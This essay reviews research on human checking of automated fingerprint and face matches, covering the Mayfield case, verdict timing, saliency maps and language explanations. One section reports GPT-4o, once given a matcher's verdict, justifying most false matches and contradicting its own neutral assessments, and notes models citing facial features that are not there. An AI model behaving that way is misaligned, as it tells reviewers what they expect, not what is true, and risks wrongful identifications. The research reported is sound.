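On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images of the prints to the FBI through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, describes in detail what followed.

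An FBI examiner marked seven features on one of the prints, such as places where a ridge ended or split in two. The FBI's computer system then looked for similar patterns among the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. Each search returned up to 20 candidates, with similarity scores but no names. The examiner settled on the candidate ranked fourth in the criminal file and, as was normal practice, did not compare the rest of that list. The candidate was Mayfield, whose fingerprints the FBI had because police had arrested him as a teenager on a charge that was later dropped.

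FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every match. The unit's chief chose a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, who confirmed the identification knowing that a colleague had already made it. The chief also agreed. The upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's finger, but they attributed this to a separate touch, possibly by another person. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither had time for a full comparison.

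Agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. They found nothing that tied him to the bombings. On 6 May, after reporters began asking about an American suspect, the FBI arrested him as a material witness, which allowed it to detain him to secure his testimony.

### How the error came to light

By then the FBI had known for three weeks that the Spanish police disagreed. The Spanish comparison of the print with Mayfield's had come back negative on 13 April. The FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed, and did not give the prints to a fresh examiner. Instead, the unit chief flew to Madrid with enlarged photographs on which the first examiner had marked the matching features.

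The Spanish officials later told the Inspector General's investigators that the presentation was impressively detailed but had not persuaded them. They assigned three teams to re-examine the prints, and the teams found differences they could not explain away.

A US court appointed an independent fingerprint expert, Kenneth Moses, who testified on 19 May that the print was Mayfield's. On the same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had traced the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day, after two weeks in custody. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised on 24 May. It first said the print was useless for identification, and did not accept until June that the print was Daoud's.

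### Features that changed after the examiner saw the candidate

The error happened partly because the two men's fingerprints were unusually similar. FBI examiners used ten of the same features to identify first Mayfield and then Daoud. Daoud's prints were not in the database, so the system returned the most similar prints it could find from other people. One expert told the investigators that he had encountered 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. Face searches can also return similar-looking people when the right person is not in the database.

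The Office of the Inspector General concluded, however, that the examiners could have avoided the error. It said a significant cause was "circular reasoning", in which they used Mayfield's clear print to decide what the murky one showed. The best evidence of this is the seven features that the examiner marked for the computer search before seeing any candidate. After seeing Mayfield's print, the examiner changed five of them. Three splits became ridge endings, one ending became a split, and another ending moved down by one ridge. The changes made the print more consistent with Mayfield's. Daoud's finger later showed that the original reading had been right for four of the five.

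The examiner also saw features that were not there. Shortly after the identification, the examiner made a chart for the Spanish police marking 15 points of similarity between the two prints. Five of those points matched nothing on Daoud's finger, and the print from the bag was blurred or ambiguous at all five. The examiners also relied on much smaller details, such as pores, none of which had a counterpart on Daoud's finger. They counted the tiny details that agreed with Mayfield's print and disregarded the many that did not.

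Like a correspondence explanation, the chart linked points in one image to points in the other. Marking the features did not help the FBI notice that some were imaginary. But the examiner drew the chart by hand to justify a conclusion already reached, so it showed a person's reasoning rather than a computer's. A display of the features the search system had compared might even have helped, by reminding the examiner of the original readings.

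The case also does not show that the examiners trusted the computer too much. Some members of an international panel that reviewed the error thought so, but the Office of the Inspector General found this unpersuasive. The same examiner had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match, and the system had offered a list, not a single answer. Seeing Mayfield's print distorted the examiner's reading, so hiding the computer's scores and ranks would not have been enough. The examiner needed to finish reading the print from the bag before looking at any candidate.

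It is also unclear how much it mattered that the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion. The investigators found no compelling evidence that it did, partly because Moses, who was under no pressure to agree with FBI colleagues, made the same mistake. But Moses also knew the FBI's answer, and he later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

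### Recording the evidence first

The FBI's rules had not forbidden any of this. The examiner told investigators that it was normal to ignore the features marked for the search and look at the print afresh during the comparison. As a result, nobody had to explain why the first reading was wrong.

After the error, the FBI laboratory began rewriting its procedures, requiring examiners to document their work, and funding research into more objective standards for declaring a match. Its review teams proposed that examiners record the similarities they relied on and the differences they explained away. They also proposed blind checks, in which the second examiner would receive the matched prints mixed with decoys. Some sets would contain only difficult non-matching pairs, so the second examiner could not assume that a colleague had already found a match.

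The Office of the Inspector General thought this left a gap, because an examiner could still write everything down after seeing the candidate. It recommended that examiners record the features of the unknown print before the comparison. Since most of that effort would be wasted on searches that find nothing, it suggested a compromise. The examiner could glance through the candidates first and, if one looked promising, put it aside and record the unknown print before going further. This saves time but weakens the protection, because the examiner has already seen the print that might bias the record.

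Forensic scientists have developed the same idea into a procedure called sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies only the evidence from the crime scene and writes down what it shows. After that, the examiner sees the suspect's sample, then any other relevant information, one step at a time. The examiner can still change an earlier reading, but the record shows what changed and when.

A reviewer of face matches could work in a similar way. Before opening the candidate list, the reviewer would note what the probe shows, such as attached earlobes and a mole on the left cheek, and which parts are too blurred to use. The reviewer would then compare the candidates without seeing their scores. Any saliency map would come last. A reviewer who had already written down the mole would find it harder to dismiss it as a shadow if the candidate had no mole.

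This is an extrapolation from fingerprints, and it may not transfer well to faces. Fingerprint examiners have standard names for ridge features and can mark their exact positions, but the shape of a stranger's face is hard to put into words. The notes would probably help most with distinct marks such as moles and scars.

### How the position on a list affects examiners

Sequential unmasking also guards against information that has nothing to do with the images. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* describes an early study by the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror, who gave five examiners pairs of prints that they had declared matches about five years earlier. Most of them changed their decisions about the same prints when they received different information about the case. Five people are too few to show how common such reversals are.

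Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) later tested the computer's influence on examiners, in what appears to be the experiment with shuffled lists that Stewart and Kukucka describe. They slipped 3,680 candidate lists of 15 prints each into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Some lists included the matching print, and they varied its position from first to last.

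The position of the matching print affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. When they declared a match with the wrong print, it was more likely to be one near the top of the list, even when the right print was further down. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), a longer report on what seems to be the same research, adds that position mattered most when examiners spent less time on a comparison. The similarity scores of the matching prints made no difference.

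This is strong evidence for the third view, because the participants were working examiners who thought the cases were real. Position on a list changed their conclusions, even though it is about the simplest display a machine can produce, without colours or reasons.

Shuffling the candidates or hiding their ranks would remove this influence, but it would also discard useful information, since a good face matcher usually ranks the right person first if that person is in the database. However, the rank does not show whether the person is in the database. A supervisor could have reviewers judge a shuffled list first and see the ranks afterwards.

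### Making people think before they see the answer

Researchers outside forensic science have tested interfaces that make people engage with a problem before relying on an AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call these cognitive forcing functions. They gave people a food-choice task with an AI that explained its suggestions in words. In one forcing design, people saw the explanation only if they asked for it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, report that the study's forcing designs, as a group, led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than showing the explanations from the start did.

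This result matters for choosing between improving a display and changing when people see it, because timing made a difference even though an explanation was available. But Buçinca and colleagues combined the results of several designs, so the separate effect of showing explanations on request is unclear. Kokje and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Papenkordt with a different result. People who asked for an explanation while classifying objects relied on the AI more. They rejected less of its correct advice but accepted just as much of its wrong advice.

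Researchers would have to vary both the order of review and the display to find out whether order matters more when people check faces. Some reviewers would see a saliency map from the start, and others would see it only after making an initial judgement. Two matching groups would see the verdict at the same points, but without a map. The closest existing experiments vary the timing but don't use a map.

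### Three experiments on when to show the verdict

Kokje and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments. Online participants in Germany decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The photographs were greyscale, front-facing and cropped to the head. A real face recognition network supplied the AI verdicts, which were right for 92.5 per cent of pairs. Participants knew that the network could make mistakes but not how often.

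In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs of photographs. The network's verdict appeared with half of the pairs. For the other half, participants could press a key to see it, which they did only 27 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. When the network was right, people did slightly better if they always saw its verdict. They did slightly better having to ask for it when the network was wrong, but this difference could be due to chance.

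People who asked for the network's verdict tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. On the pairs the network got wrong, people did best when they had not asked. But they presumably asked about the pairs they found difficult, where they would have made more mistakes anyway, so this does not mean that asking made them gullible.

The second experiment, with 77 people, always showed the verdict and varied whether a similarity rating appeared automatically or on request. Again, overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Participants asked for the rating on about 13 per cent of pairs, and more often when the network was wrong (20 per cent) than when it was right (12 per cent). They seemed to ask when they doubted the verdict, and seeing the rating did not remove the doubt. They followed the network less on these pairs, and so rejected more of its correct verdicts. They also judged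 its wrong verdicts most accurately after asking, but this difference was not significant.

The third experiment came closest to the forensic ideal of judging first. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without help, 40 with the verdict beside the photographs, and 40 where they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. When it did, they could change their answer, and did so 44 per cent of the time.

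Both kinds of help made people more accurate than working alone, but the difference between the two was not significant. The delayed verdict was the only arrangement in the three experiments in which people did better than the network alone, with 93.17 per cent of pairs correct compared with the network's 92.5. *AI-augmented decision-making in one-to-one face matching*, a conference abstract about this research by Kokje, Lermer and Gaube, presents this as the first time that people and the AI together beat the AI alone. The full paper calls the gain marginal. The gain is about one extra correct answer in 150 pairs, and the paper gives no significance test for it.

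The errors show more than the overall accuracy does. These are the shares of all pairs in each arrangement:

| Type of error | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Saw a wrong verdict and accepted it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the network's mistake unaided, so never saw its verdict | Not applicable | 1.92% |
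| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Delaying the network's verdict more than halved the share of pairs on which people accepted wrong advice they had seen. But people often made the network's mistake by themselves, and then nothing prompted them to look again. Counting those pairs, they agreed with about 38 per cent of the network's errors when the verdict was delayed. When they saw the verdict from the start, they agreed with about 28 per cent and did significantly better on the pairs the network got wrong.

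People get a second look only when they disagree with the network. If the network is wrong about a pair, people who make the same mistake are not prompted to reconsider, while people who answer correctly are shown the network's wrong answer. The second look can therefore only reduce accuracy on such pairs. It can help only on pairs that the network gets right, which were the great majority in this experiment. This design is a poor fit for a reviewer whose main job is to catch the matcher's errors. A safer rule might send some of the agreed matches to a second reviewer who does not know the first one's answer.

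Judging first also made people reluctant to accept good advice. When a correct verdict contradicted their first answer, they kept the wrong answer 41 per cent of the time. Those who switched to the right answer were no more confident than people who made errors. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, because people either reject correct advice or never see it. They suggest the delay may suit high-risk work such as passport control, where some scepticism is useful. They also note that when a matcher is much more accurate than people, rejecting its correct verdicts may do more harm than accepting its wrong ones.

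These are direct tests of people checking face matches, but they provide little evidence on wrong verdicts because the network was wrong on only three of every 40 pairs. The participants also did not check faces for a living. The main analysis combines false matches with missed ones, although a false match is the error that can lead to a wrongful arrest.

In a real police search, unlike in the experiments, the reviewer sees a candidate only because the matcher selected that person. The reviewer can study the probe image alone first, but cannot compare the two faces without knowing that the matcher rated them as similar, even if the score and rank are hidden. At a passport gate, by contrast, an officer can compare the traveller with the photograph before seeing any verdict.

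## Does a saliency map look different when the match is false?

A saliency map can help a reviewer reject a false match only if it differs from the map for a true one, whether the reviewer sees it before or after comparing the faces. Researchers can look for a difference without recruiting reviewers, by comparing maps for pairs of photographs they already know to be true or false matches. The published examples suggest that maps can reveal an obvious flaw, such as a score that depends on glasses, but when two strangers look alike, the maps mostly highlight the features the two faces share.

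### How CorrRISE draws a map

Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, introduced a method called CorrRISE, which works with any matcher because it needs only the scores. They developed it further in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024). To explain the score for photographs A and B, the software goes through these steps:

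1. It blacks out ten small squares at random positions in photograph A. Together they hide roughly half of the picture.
2. The matcher scores this masked version of A against the complete photograph B. The score is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two templates point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.
3. The software repeats this with 1,000 different masks.
4. For each pixel, it calculates the correlation between the pixel being visible and the score being high.
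5. Pixels with a positive correlation go into a similarity map, and pixels with a negative one go into a dissimilarity map.

It then does the same for photograph B. It masks only one photograph at a time because a matcher can wrongly match two different people when both faces are masked.

In symbols, the value of the map at pixel x is

$$S(x) = \operatorname{corr}\big(M_k(x),\, s_k\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 1000$$

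where M_k(x) is 1 if mask k leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, and s_k is the score with that mask.

An invented example with four masks and three parts of the face shows how this works:

| Mask | Parts hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brows and nose | 0.30 |
| 2 | Brows and chin | 0.55 |
| 3 | Nose and chin | 0.45 |
| 4 | Background only | 0.60 |

Masks 2 and 4 leave the nose visible, and their average score is 0.575. Masks 1 and 3 hide it, and their average is 0.375. The score is therefore higher when the matcher can see the nose. The same calculation for each part gives:

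| Part | Average score when visible | Average score when hidden | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.87 |
| Brows | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.44 |
| Chin | 0.450 | 0.500 | −0.22 |

The similarity map would colour the nose strongly and the brows more faintly, while the dissimilarity map would mark the chin.

The correlation measures how regularly the score rises and falls with a part of the face, but not by how much. If every change in the score in this example were a tenth as large, the correlations and the map would be the same. A strongly coloured nose therefore doesn't mean the match depended on the nose, because the score might still have been well above the threshold without it.

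### Working backwards from the template

Scoring a pair a thousand times is slow. A faster approach is to work backwards through the network, although this requires access to its internal calculations. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, take each number in a photograph's template and calculate how sensitive it is to a small change in each pixel, which is its gradient. This produces one map per number. They then add the maps together, giving the map for the kth number the weight

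$$w_k = \frac{a_k b_k}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert} - \frac{t}{N}$$

Here a and b are the two templates, N is how many numbers each contains, and t is the threshold. The first term is the kth number's contribution to the cosine similarity, so the weights add up to the pair's score minus the threshold. That sum is positive for every declared match, true or false. Pixels with a positive total go into the similarity map, and the rest go into the dissimilarity map.

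Both methods define the explanation according to the matcher's decision, as a map of similar regions if the matcher accepts a pair and of dissimilar regions if it rejects the pair. So a reviewer checking a match would see mainly similarities unless the screen's designers chose to show both maps.

### How developers score maps without people

Developers usually judge a saliency map by whether it marks the pixels the matcher depends on. In the deletion test, Lu and colleagues blacked out the most strongly marked pixels in every photograph of a test set, a few more at each step, and recorded how quickly the matcher's accuracy fell. In the insertion test, they started with blank images and added the marked pixels back. Each test's score is the area under the accuracy curve, so a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion.

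On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of face photographs, CorrRISE's similarity maps scored 23.4 on deletion and 87.2 on insertion. An adapted version of Grad-CAM, a popular method for explaining image labels, scored 50.0 on deletion and 68.9 on insertion.

These tests measure faithfulness, but false matches hardly affect the results. Lu and colleagues tested similarity maps on pairs showing the same person and dissimilarity maps on pairs showing different people. Their main matcher, ArcFace, judged about 99.53 per cent of the pairs in this set correctly, so a method could score very well even if its maps looked the same for true and false matches.

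CorrRISE did much worse on dissimilarity maps, where a reviewer would look for a warning. Its deletion score was 79.6, compared with 45.0 for the gradient method. Lu and colleagues explain that two strangers usually have a low similarity score already, so hiding parts of a face barely changes it. They added a correction that improved the deletion score to 63.7. But the correction's weight falls as the similarity score rises, from full weight at 0 to about half at 0.3, so it helps least with the high-scoring pairs of strangers that cause false matches.

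Different methods can also mark different facial features as the basis for the same match. For the top candidate in one search, CorrRISE marked the nose and beard, one gradient method marked the eyebrows, and another marked the nose. The three methods had similar deletion scores on that set of photographs, between 14.3 and 15.0, so the scores give a reviewer little reason to believe one map over another.

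### A test with a known answer

Williford and colleagues created a test called the inpainting game, in which they knew what the map should show. They used software to repaint one region of the face at a time, such as the nose or the eyebrows, in 561 photographs of 95 people. Some of these changes made a matcher treat the result as a different person. A saliency method then received three images: a probe, an ordinary photograph of the same person, and a repainted photograph. It had to mark the part of the probe that distinguished the real person from the altered version.

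To score the map, the researchers replaced the marked pixels with those of a repainted probe and checked whether the matcher switched to the altered identity. With one matcher, their best method caused the switch in 44 per cent of cases when it was allowed to wrongly mark 1 per cent of the unchanged pixels, and in 82 per cent when it was allowed 5 per cent.

This is closer to the reviewer's problem, because the map has to locate a difference between two lookalikes. But the method needs a photograph of the right person, which a reviewer looking at a false match may not have. Williford and colleagues also kept only the cases in which the matcher could tell the two identities apart, so the game leaves out the lookalikes that a matcher confuses. For this matcher, they kept 543 of 3,648 cases.

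### Does the map depend on the matcher at all?

A saliency method could produce sensible-looking maps simply by colouring the middle of every face. Lu and colleagues raise this possibility when discussing a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which suggested that saliency heatmaps can be independent of the model or the image. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test in which researchers replace everything the network has learned with random numbers. A map that reflects what the network learned should then lose its structure, while one that only traces the features of the photograph will look much the same.

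When Lu and colleagues did this to a face matcher, the CorrRISE maps became meaningless, so the maps depend on the trained network. Faithful maps must have this dependence, but it doesn't show that they are accurate in detail.

*Frequency Matters* (Huber, Boutros and Damer, 2025) describes two further limits. First, neural networks like those in face matchers respond not only to visible features but also to fine, repeating patterns of light and dark that people cannot see. A saliency map doesn't show these patterns. Second, some methods hide parts of an image, but the matcher did not learn from pictures with pieces missing. Its response to them may therefore reveal little about how it handles a normal photograph, and this applies to every such method.

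### Published maps of false matches

Lu and colleagues show CorrRISE maps for three false matches. In two of them, ArcFace had matched the probe image to both the right person and a lookalike. The maps marked the lookalike's nose and mouth as similar to the probe and showed no significant dissimilar region.

In the third example, ArcFace matched two different people, but another matcher, AdaFace, rejected the pair. ArcFace's map showed strong similarity and very little dissimilarity, while AdaFace's showed strong dissimilarity. A reviewer who saw both maps would have good reason to doubt the match, but the matchers' conflicting results would have given the same warning without the maps.

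True matches, by contrast, often have dissimilar regions. In the examples from Lu and colleagues, these regions tended to fall on the background, hats and face masks. A reviewer who treated dissimilar regions as a warning would have been more suspicious of a true match wearing a hat than of these lookalikes.

The only visible sign of a false match was that the lookalikes' similarity maps had weaker colours than the maps for the right people. This might help someone who could see the two maps side by side, but a reviewer with a single candidate has nothing to compare the colours with. Weaker colours may also reflect little more than a lower score, which the reviewer can read directly. Three examples chosen by the developers cannot show how often false matches look like this.

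Other examples suggest that maps can be useful when the problem is easier to see. In one list of five candidates, the map showed that the fourth and fifth resembled the probe mainly in their glasses. In a missed match between a front view and a side view of the same person, the dissimilarity map marked an eye that was hidden in the side view. A reviewer could see from this that the pose had lowered the score, but in a police search with a threshold, missed matches never reach the reviewer.

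### Linking matching points

To add anything to the score, a display should look different for true and false matches that have the same score. Shrack, Haucke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* for PAIR-X, a correspondence explanation designed mainly for ecologists who use software to recognise individual animals in photographs. The software works like a face matcher, but the researchers did not test PAIR-X on human faces.

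PAIR-X starts partway through the network, which by then has divided each photograph into a grid and described each cell with a list of numbers. For every cell in one photograph, PAIR-X finds the cell in the other with the most similar list. It keeps the pair only if each cell is the other's closest match.

This leaves many pairs that had little to do with the score, so PAIR-X filters them by relevance. It traces the final score back through the network and divides it among the contributing cells, and each cell's share is its relevance. A pair's relevance is the product of its two cells' relevance, and the display shows the most relevant pairs (20 in the published examples). Lines connect the matching points, and a second picture colours the pixels that contributed to those matches, using the same colour for corresponding parts of the two animals.

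This lets a reviewer compare one patch of a giraffe's coat with the patch the software matched to it. An ordinary saliency map might colour the whole side of the animal.

### Testing pairs with the same score

Shrack and colleagues used 34 sets of animal photographs and one of buildings. They substituted two calculations for human judgments of whether the displays looked convincing. The first, alignment, measured whether the matched points were where they should be if both photographs showed the same object from slightly different angles. The second, coverage, measured the share of the relevant regions that PAIR-X matched.

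They then took high-scoring correct and incorrect pairs and sorted them into ten groups with similar scores. Within each group, they compared the two kinds of pair using the Bhattacharyya distance:

$$D = -\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, n_i}$$

To calculate the distance for a measure such as alignment, the researchers divided its possible results into small ranges. The share of correct pairs that fall in the ith range is p_i, and the share of incorrect pairs is n_i. The distance is 0 if the correct and incorrect pairs have identical results, and it grows as they overlap less. The researchers made it negative if the incorrect pairs had better results on average.

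For a sense of scale, suppose every display looks either plausible or implausible. If 91 per cent of correct pairs and 9 per cent of incorrect pairs looked plausible, the distance would be about 0.56. If the figures were 65 and 35 per cent, the distance would be about 0.05, and a reviewer who judged by plausibility alone would be wrong about a third of the time.

The researchers repeated the test with a second recognition model. These are the results for three of the animals:

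| Photographs | Alignment, main model | Coverage, main model | Alignment, second model | Coverage, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffes | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Dog faces | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Macaque faces | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Giraffes have dense patterns that differ between animals. When the software wrongly matches two giraffes, the points it links tend not to line up, so a person checking the match can see a sign of the error in the display that is missing from the score.

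With the main model, the displays for dogs hardly differed between correct and incorrect pairs. Shrack and colleagues explain that PAIR-X links eyes to eyes and noses to noses even when the dogs are different, especially if they are the same breed. Two dogs may differ only slightly in the spacing of their features, and lines between the features don't make that difference obvious. The researchers warn that the displays can be misleading for incorrect matches of this kind.

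The second model, however, separated the dogs well, so the result for dogs depends heavily on which model PAIR-X is explaining. Macaque faces showed little separation with either model. Separation was also weak for two sets of chimpanzee photographs, with distances of at most 0.24 for the main model and 0.03 for the second. It can be weak even for animals with patterned coats, since leopards reached only 0.04 and 0.01 with the main model.

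### What giraffes and macaques suggest about people

Human faces are probably more like macaque faces than giraffe coats. Everyone has eyes above a nose and a mouth below it, so lines drawn between two strangers' faces would look about as orderly as lines drawn between two photographs of the same person. Shrack and colleagues found PAIR-X more useful for unpatterned animals that had unusual markings, so it might help with people who have moles, scars or tattoos. But the displays got worse as the poses differed more, which would be a problem when police compare a camera still with a custody photograph.

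PAIR-X can also expose errors that have nothing to do with the animal. For some bird photographs, it showed that the software was matching the background. It also helped the researchers notice that some pictures supposedly of different dogs were distorted copies of the same picture. A person can recognise these problems immediately, as with the glasses in the face search.

If software can measure a difference between the displays for true and false matches, people may not need to look for it. Shrack and colleagues suggest that this information could make the recognition model more accurate. The improved model might then reject matches between giraffes whose patterns don't line up, and reviewers would be left with errors that the display doesn't reveal.

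Shrack and colleagues interviewed three experts who identify giraffes, one of whom had reviewed more than 100,000 images. These experts often check five to twenty candidates for each photograph, which is similar to reviewing a candidate list in a police search. All three found PAIR-X useful and preferred it to a Grad-CAM heatmap. Shrack and colleagues conclude that PAIR-X helps people distinguish correct from incorrect matches, but they did not measure the experts' accuracy with or without it. Other studies, including Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on bird labels, have given people similar displays and counted their mistakes.

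### Explanations in words

An AI can also explain a match in ordinary language. Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and respond in text. *VerLM* (2026) describes one designed to decide whether two photographs show the same person and to explain its answer in either a short summary or a detailed comparison.

If a separate matcher found the candidate, such a model can describe the two faces but has no access to the matcher's calculations. Its text may cite similar noses when the matcher's score depended on the brows. In this respect, the text is less faithful than a saliency map, which is derived from the matcher's scores or calculations.

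Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, tested whether explanations from GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, depend on the information the model is given about a face matcher's decision. They gave it 200 pairs of faces that the matcher, AdaFace, had already classified. Fifty were false matches, 50 were missed matches, and AdaFace had classified the other 100 correctly.

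The researchers asked about each pair in three ways. In one version, they gave AdaFace's score and verdict and asked GPT-4o to explain why the verdict was right. In another, they gave only the score and asked for an explanation. In the third, they mentioned neither and simply asked whether the two photographs showed the same person. GPT-4o's conclusions were correct this often:

| Information given to GPT-4o | False matches | Missed matches | Pairs AdaFace got right |
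|---|---|---|---|
| Score and verdict | 6 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Score only | 12 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Neither | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100 of 100 |

When the prompt included the verdict, GPT-4o justified most of the false matches. For one pair, it listed eye spacing as one of the similarities that explained the match. When the researchers asked the neutral question about the same two photographs, it listed eye spacing as one of the differences showing that they were of different people. For many false matches, GPT-4o described mismatched features and still concluded that the faces matched.

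The first question encouraged this by asking why the two people were the same, not whether they were. But a developer who wants software to explain a match could easily write a similar instruction. The reviewer would then see a fluent argument for the matcher's answer, whether or not it was right.

The perfect results for the neutral question probably overstate GPT-4o's ability, because some of AdaFace's errors came from badly cropped photographs. The researchers also selected a harder set of 2,000 pairs of strangers that AdaFace had wrongly matched. GPT-4o correctly judged 68 per cent of them, and Grok-4, a model from xAI, only 26 per cent. Since GPT-4o still caught many of AdaFace's errors, a vision-language model may be more useful as an independent second opinion than as a source of explanations, provided that it isn't given the matcher's answer.

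Newer models can also do the matching themselves. Estrada-Real and colleagues tested four of them on 200,000 pairs. The best, Gemma, had an error rate of 1.3 per cent at the threshold where false and missed matches are equally common, compared with 5.6 per cent for the best of three dedicated face matchers. At a stricter threshold of one false match in 10,000 comparisons, Gemma missed 21 per cent of true matches, while the dedicated matchers missed about 6 per cent.

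Estrada-Real and colleagues caution that a text explanation may not represent how the model reached its decision, even when the same model produces both the score and the explanation. They also describe a 2026 study in which vision-language models became more accurate when given a matcher's scores and decisions, but mentioned facial features that nobody could verify or that were not there.

An explanation can describe the faces accurately and still support the wrong answer. Gemma gave photographs of two different people a similarity score of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical. Estrada-Real and colleagues judged this explanation specific and consistent with the photographs.

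Written explanations were more revealing when a model had made a cruder mistake. In one missed match, explanations from two models described one person as male and the other as female, although both photographs showed the same individual. One photograph contained a second face, which probably caused the error. A reviewer who read such an explanation could look at the photograph and see that the models had described the wrong person.

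## What the machine's verdict alone does to reviewers

A reviewer who sees a saliency map or a written explanation has usually seen the matcher's answer too, so any test of a map has to separate its effect from the answer's. Several experiments have measured the effect of the answer alone. Their participants checked faces, so the evidence is direct, but none of the experiments included a map.

### People who see only the faces

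The baseline is a reviewer who sees no machine output. Edakoth and colleagues tested untrained people under this condition, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. To choose the pairs, the researchers compared photographs of 2,087 people using each of the four matchers and found the thresholds that gave each matcher false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These thresholds divided the false matches into three bands. From each band, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs, leaving out twins. Each reviewer judged nine false matches and three true ones from a single matcher.

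| False match rates that bound the band | False matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% (calculated from d′ and c) | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Detection fell from 91.5 to 79 per cent, while wrong acceptances more than doubled. A sentence in the paper's discussion incorrectly describes detection as falling by more than half.

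The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people can distinguish two things and how willing they are to give a particular answer. The theory assumes that each pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of likeness. This impression is stronger on average for pairs showing the same person than for pairs showing different people, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The reviewer answers "same" whenever the impression is stronger than some personal cut-off.

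Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two sets, in standard deviations. At 0 the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to say "same", and a negative c means the opposite. If H is the share of true matches that reviewers accept and F is the share of false matches they accept, then

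$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50 per cent at 0. In the strictest band, H was 0.67 and F was 0.21. Since z(0.67) is about 0.44 and z(0.21) is about −0.81, d′ is about 1.24 and c is about 0.18, allowing for rounding.

The distinction matters for saliency maps because a useful map would raise d′, while a merely persuasive one would only lower c. If a map helped these reviewers see real differences, raising d′ to 2 without changing c, they would accept 79 per cent of true matches and only 12 per cent of false ones. If the map instead made them readier to say "same", lowering c to −0.1 without changing d′, they would accept 76 per cent of true matches and 30 per cent of false ones. Someone who looked only at the true matches would think the two maps were about equally good.

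Reviewers also did better with some matchers than others, although all four were similarly accurate. In the strictest band, the reported d′ and c imply that people accepted about 17 per cent of the false matches from two matchers and about 29 per cent of those from another. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider how easily people can catch a matcher's errors, as well as how many it makes. But each figure depends on only three pairs of faces, so a few unusually close lookalikes could account for much of the difference.

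### A search of one million faces

Suppose the police search a database of one million people for a man who is not in it, using a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. On average, the search will return 10 false candidates (1,000,000 ÷ 100,000). If a reviewer wrongly accepts 21 per cent of them, about two innocent people will be misidentified. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that the reviewer accepts at least one false candidate is about 90 per cent.

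This calculation assumes that the false match rate holds for this probe and this database, and that the reviewer judges each candidate separately, without seeing a score or verdict. It also assumes that the reviewer is as accurate as the untrained people in the experiment were with good photographs.

Reviewers would probably do worse with a blurred camera still or a database of a million people, which contains closer lookalikes than one of 2,087 does. But a reviewer who knows that at most one candidate can be the culprit might accept only one, and a trained examiner would probably accept fewer candidates than an untrained one would. The experiment also used the hardest pairs in each band.

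A stricter threshold makes each false candidate harder to reject, but it prevents far more errors than it causes. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the same search would produce about 1,000 false candidates. A reviewer who accepted only 8.5 per cent of them would wrongly accept about 85.

### How a label changes the answer

In 2018, the psychologists Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann published one of the first experiments to add a machine's verdict to a face-matching task. Carragher and Hancock (2022) describe it in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Each pair of faces came with a label from a fictitious matcher. The label was correct on 60 per cent of trials, wrong on 20 per cent and "unresolved" on 20 per cent. People were less accurate when the label was wrong or unresolved than when it was correct. Fysh and Bindemann suggested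 that labels might draw attention away from the faces.

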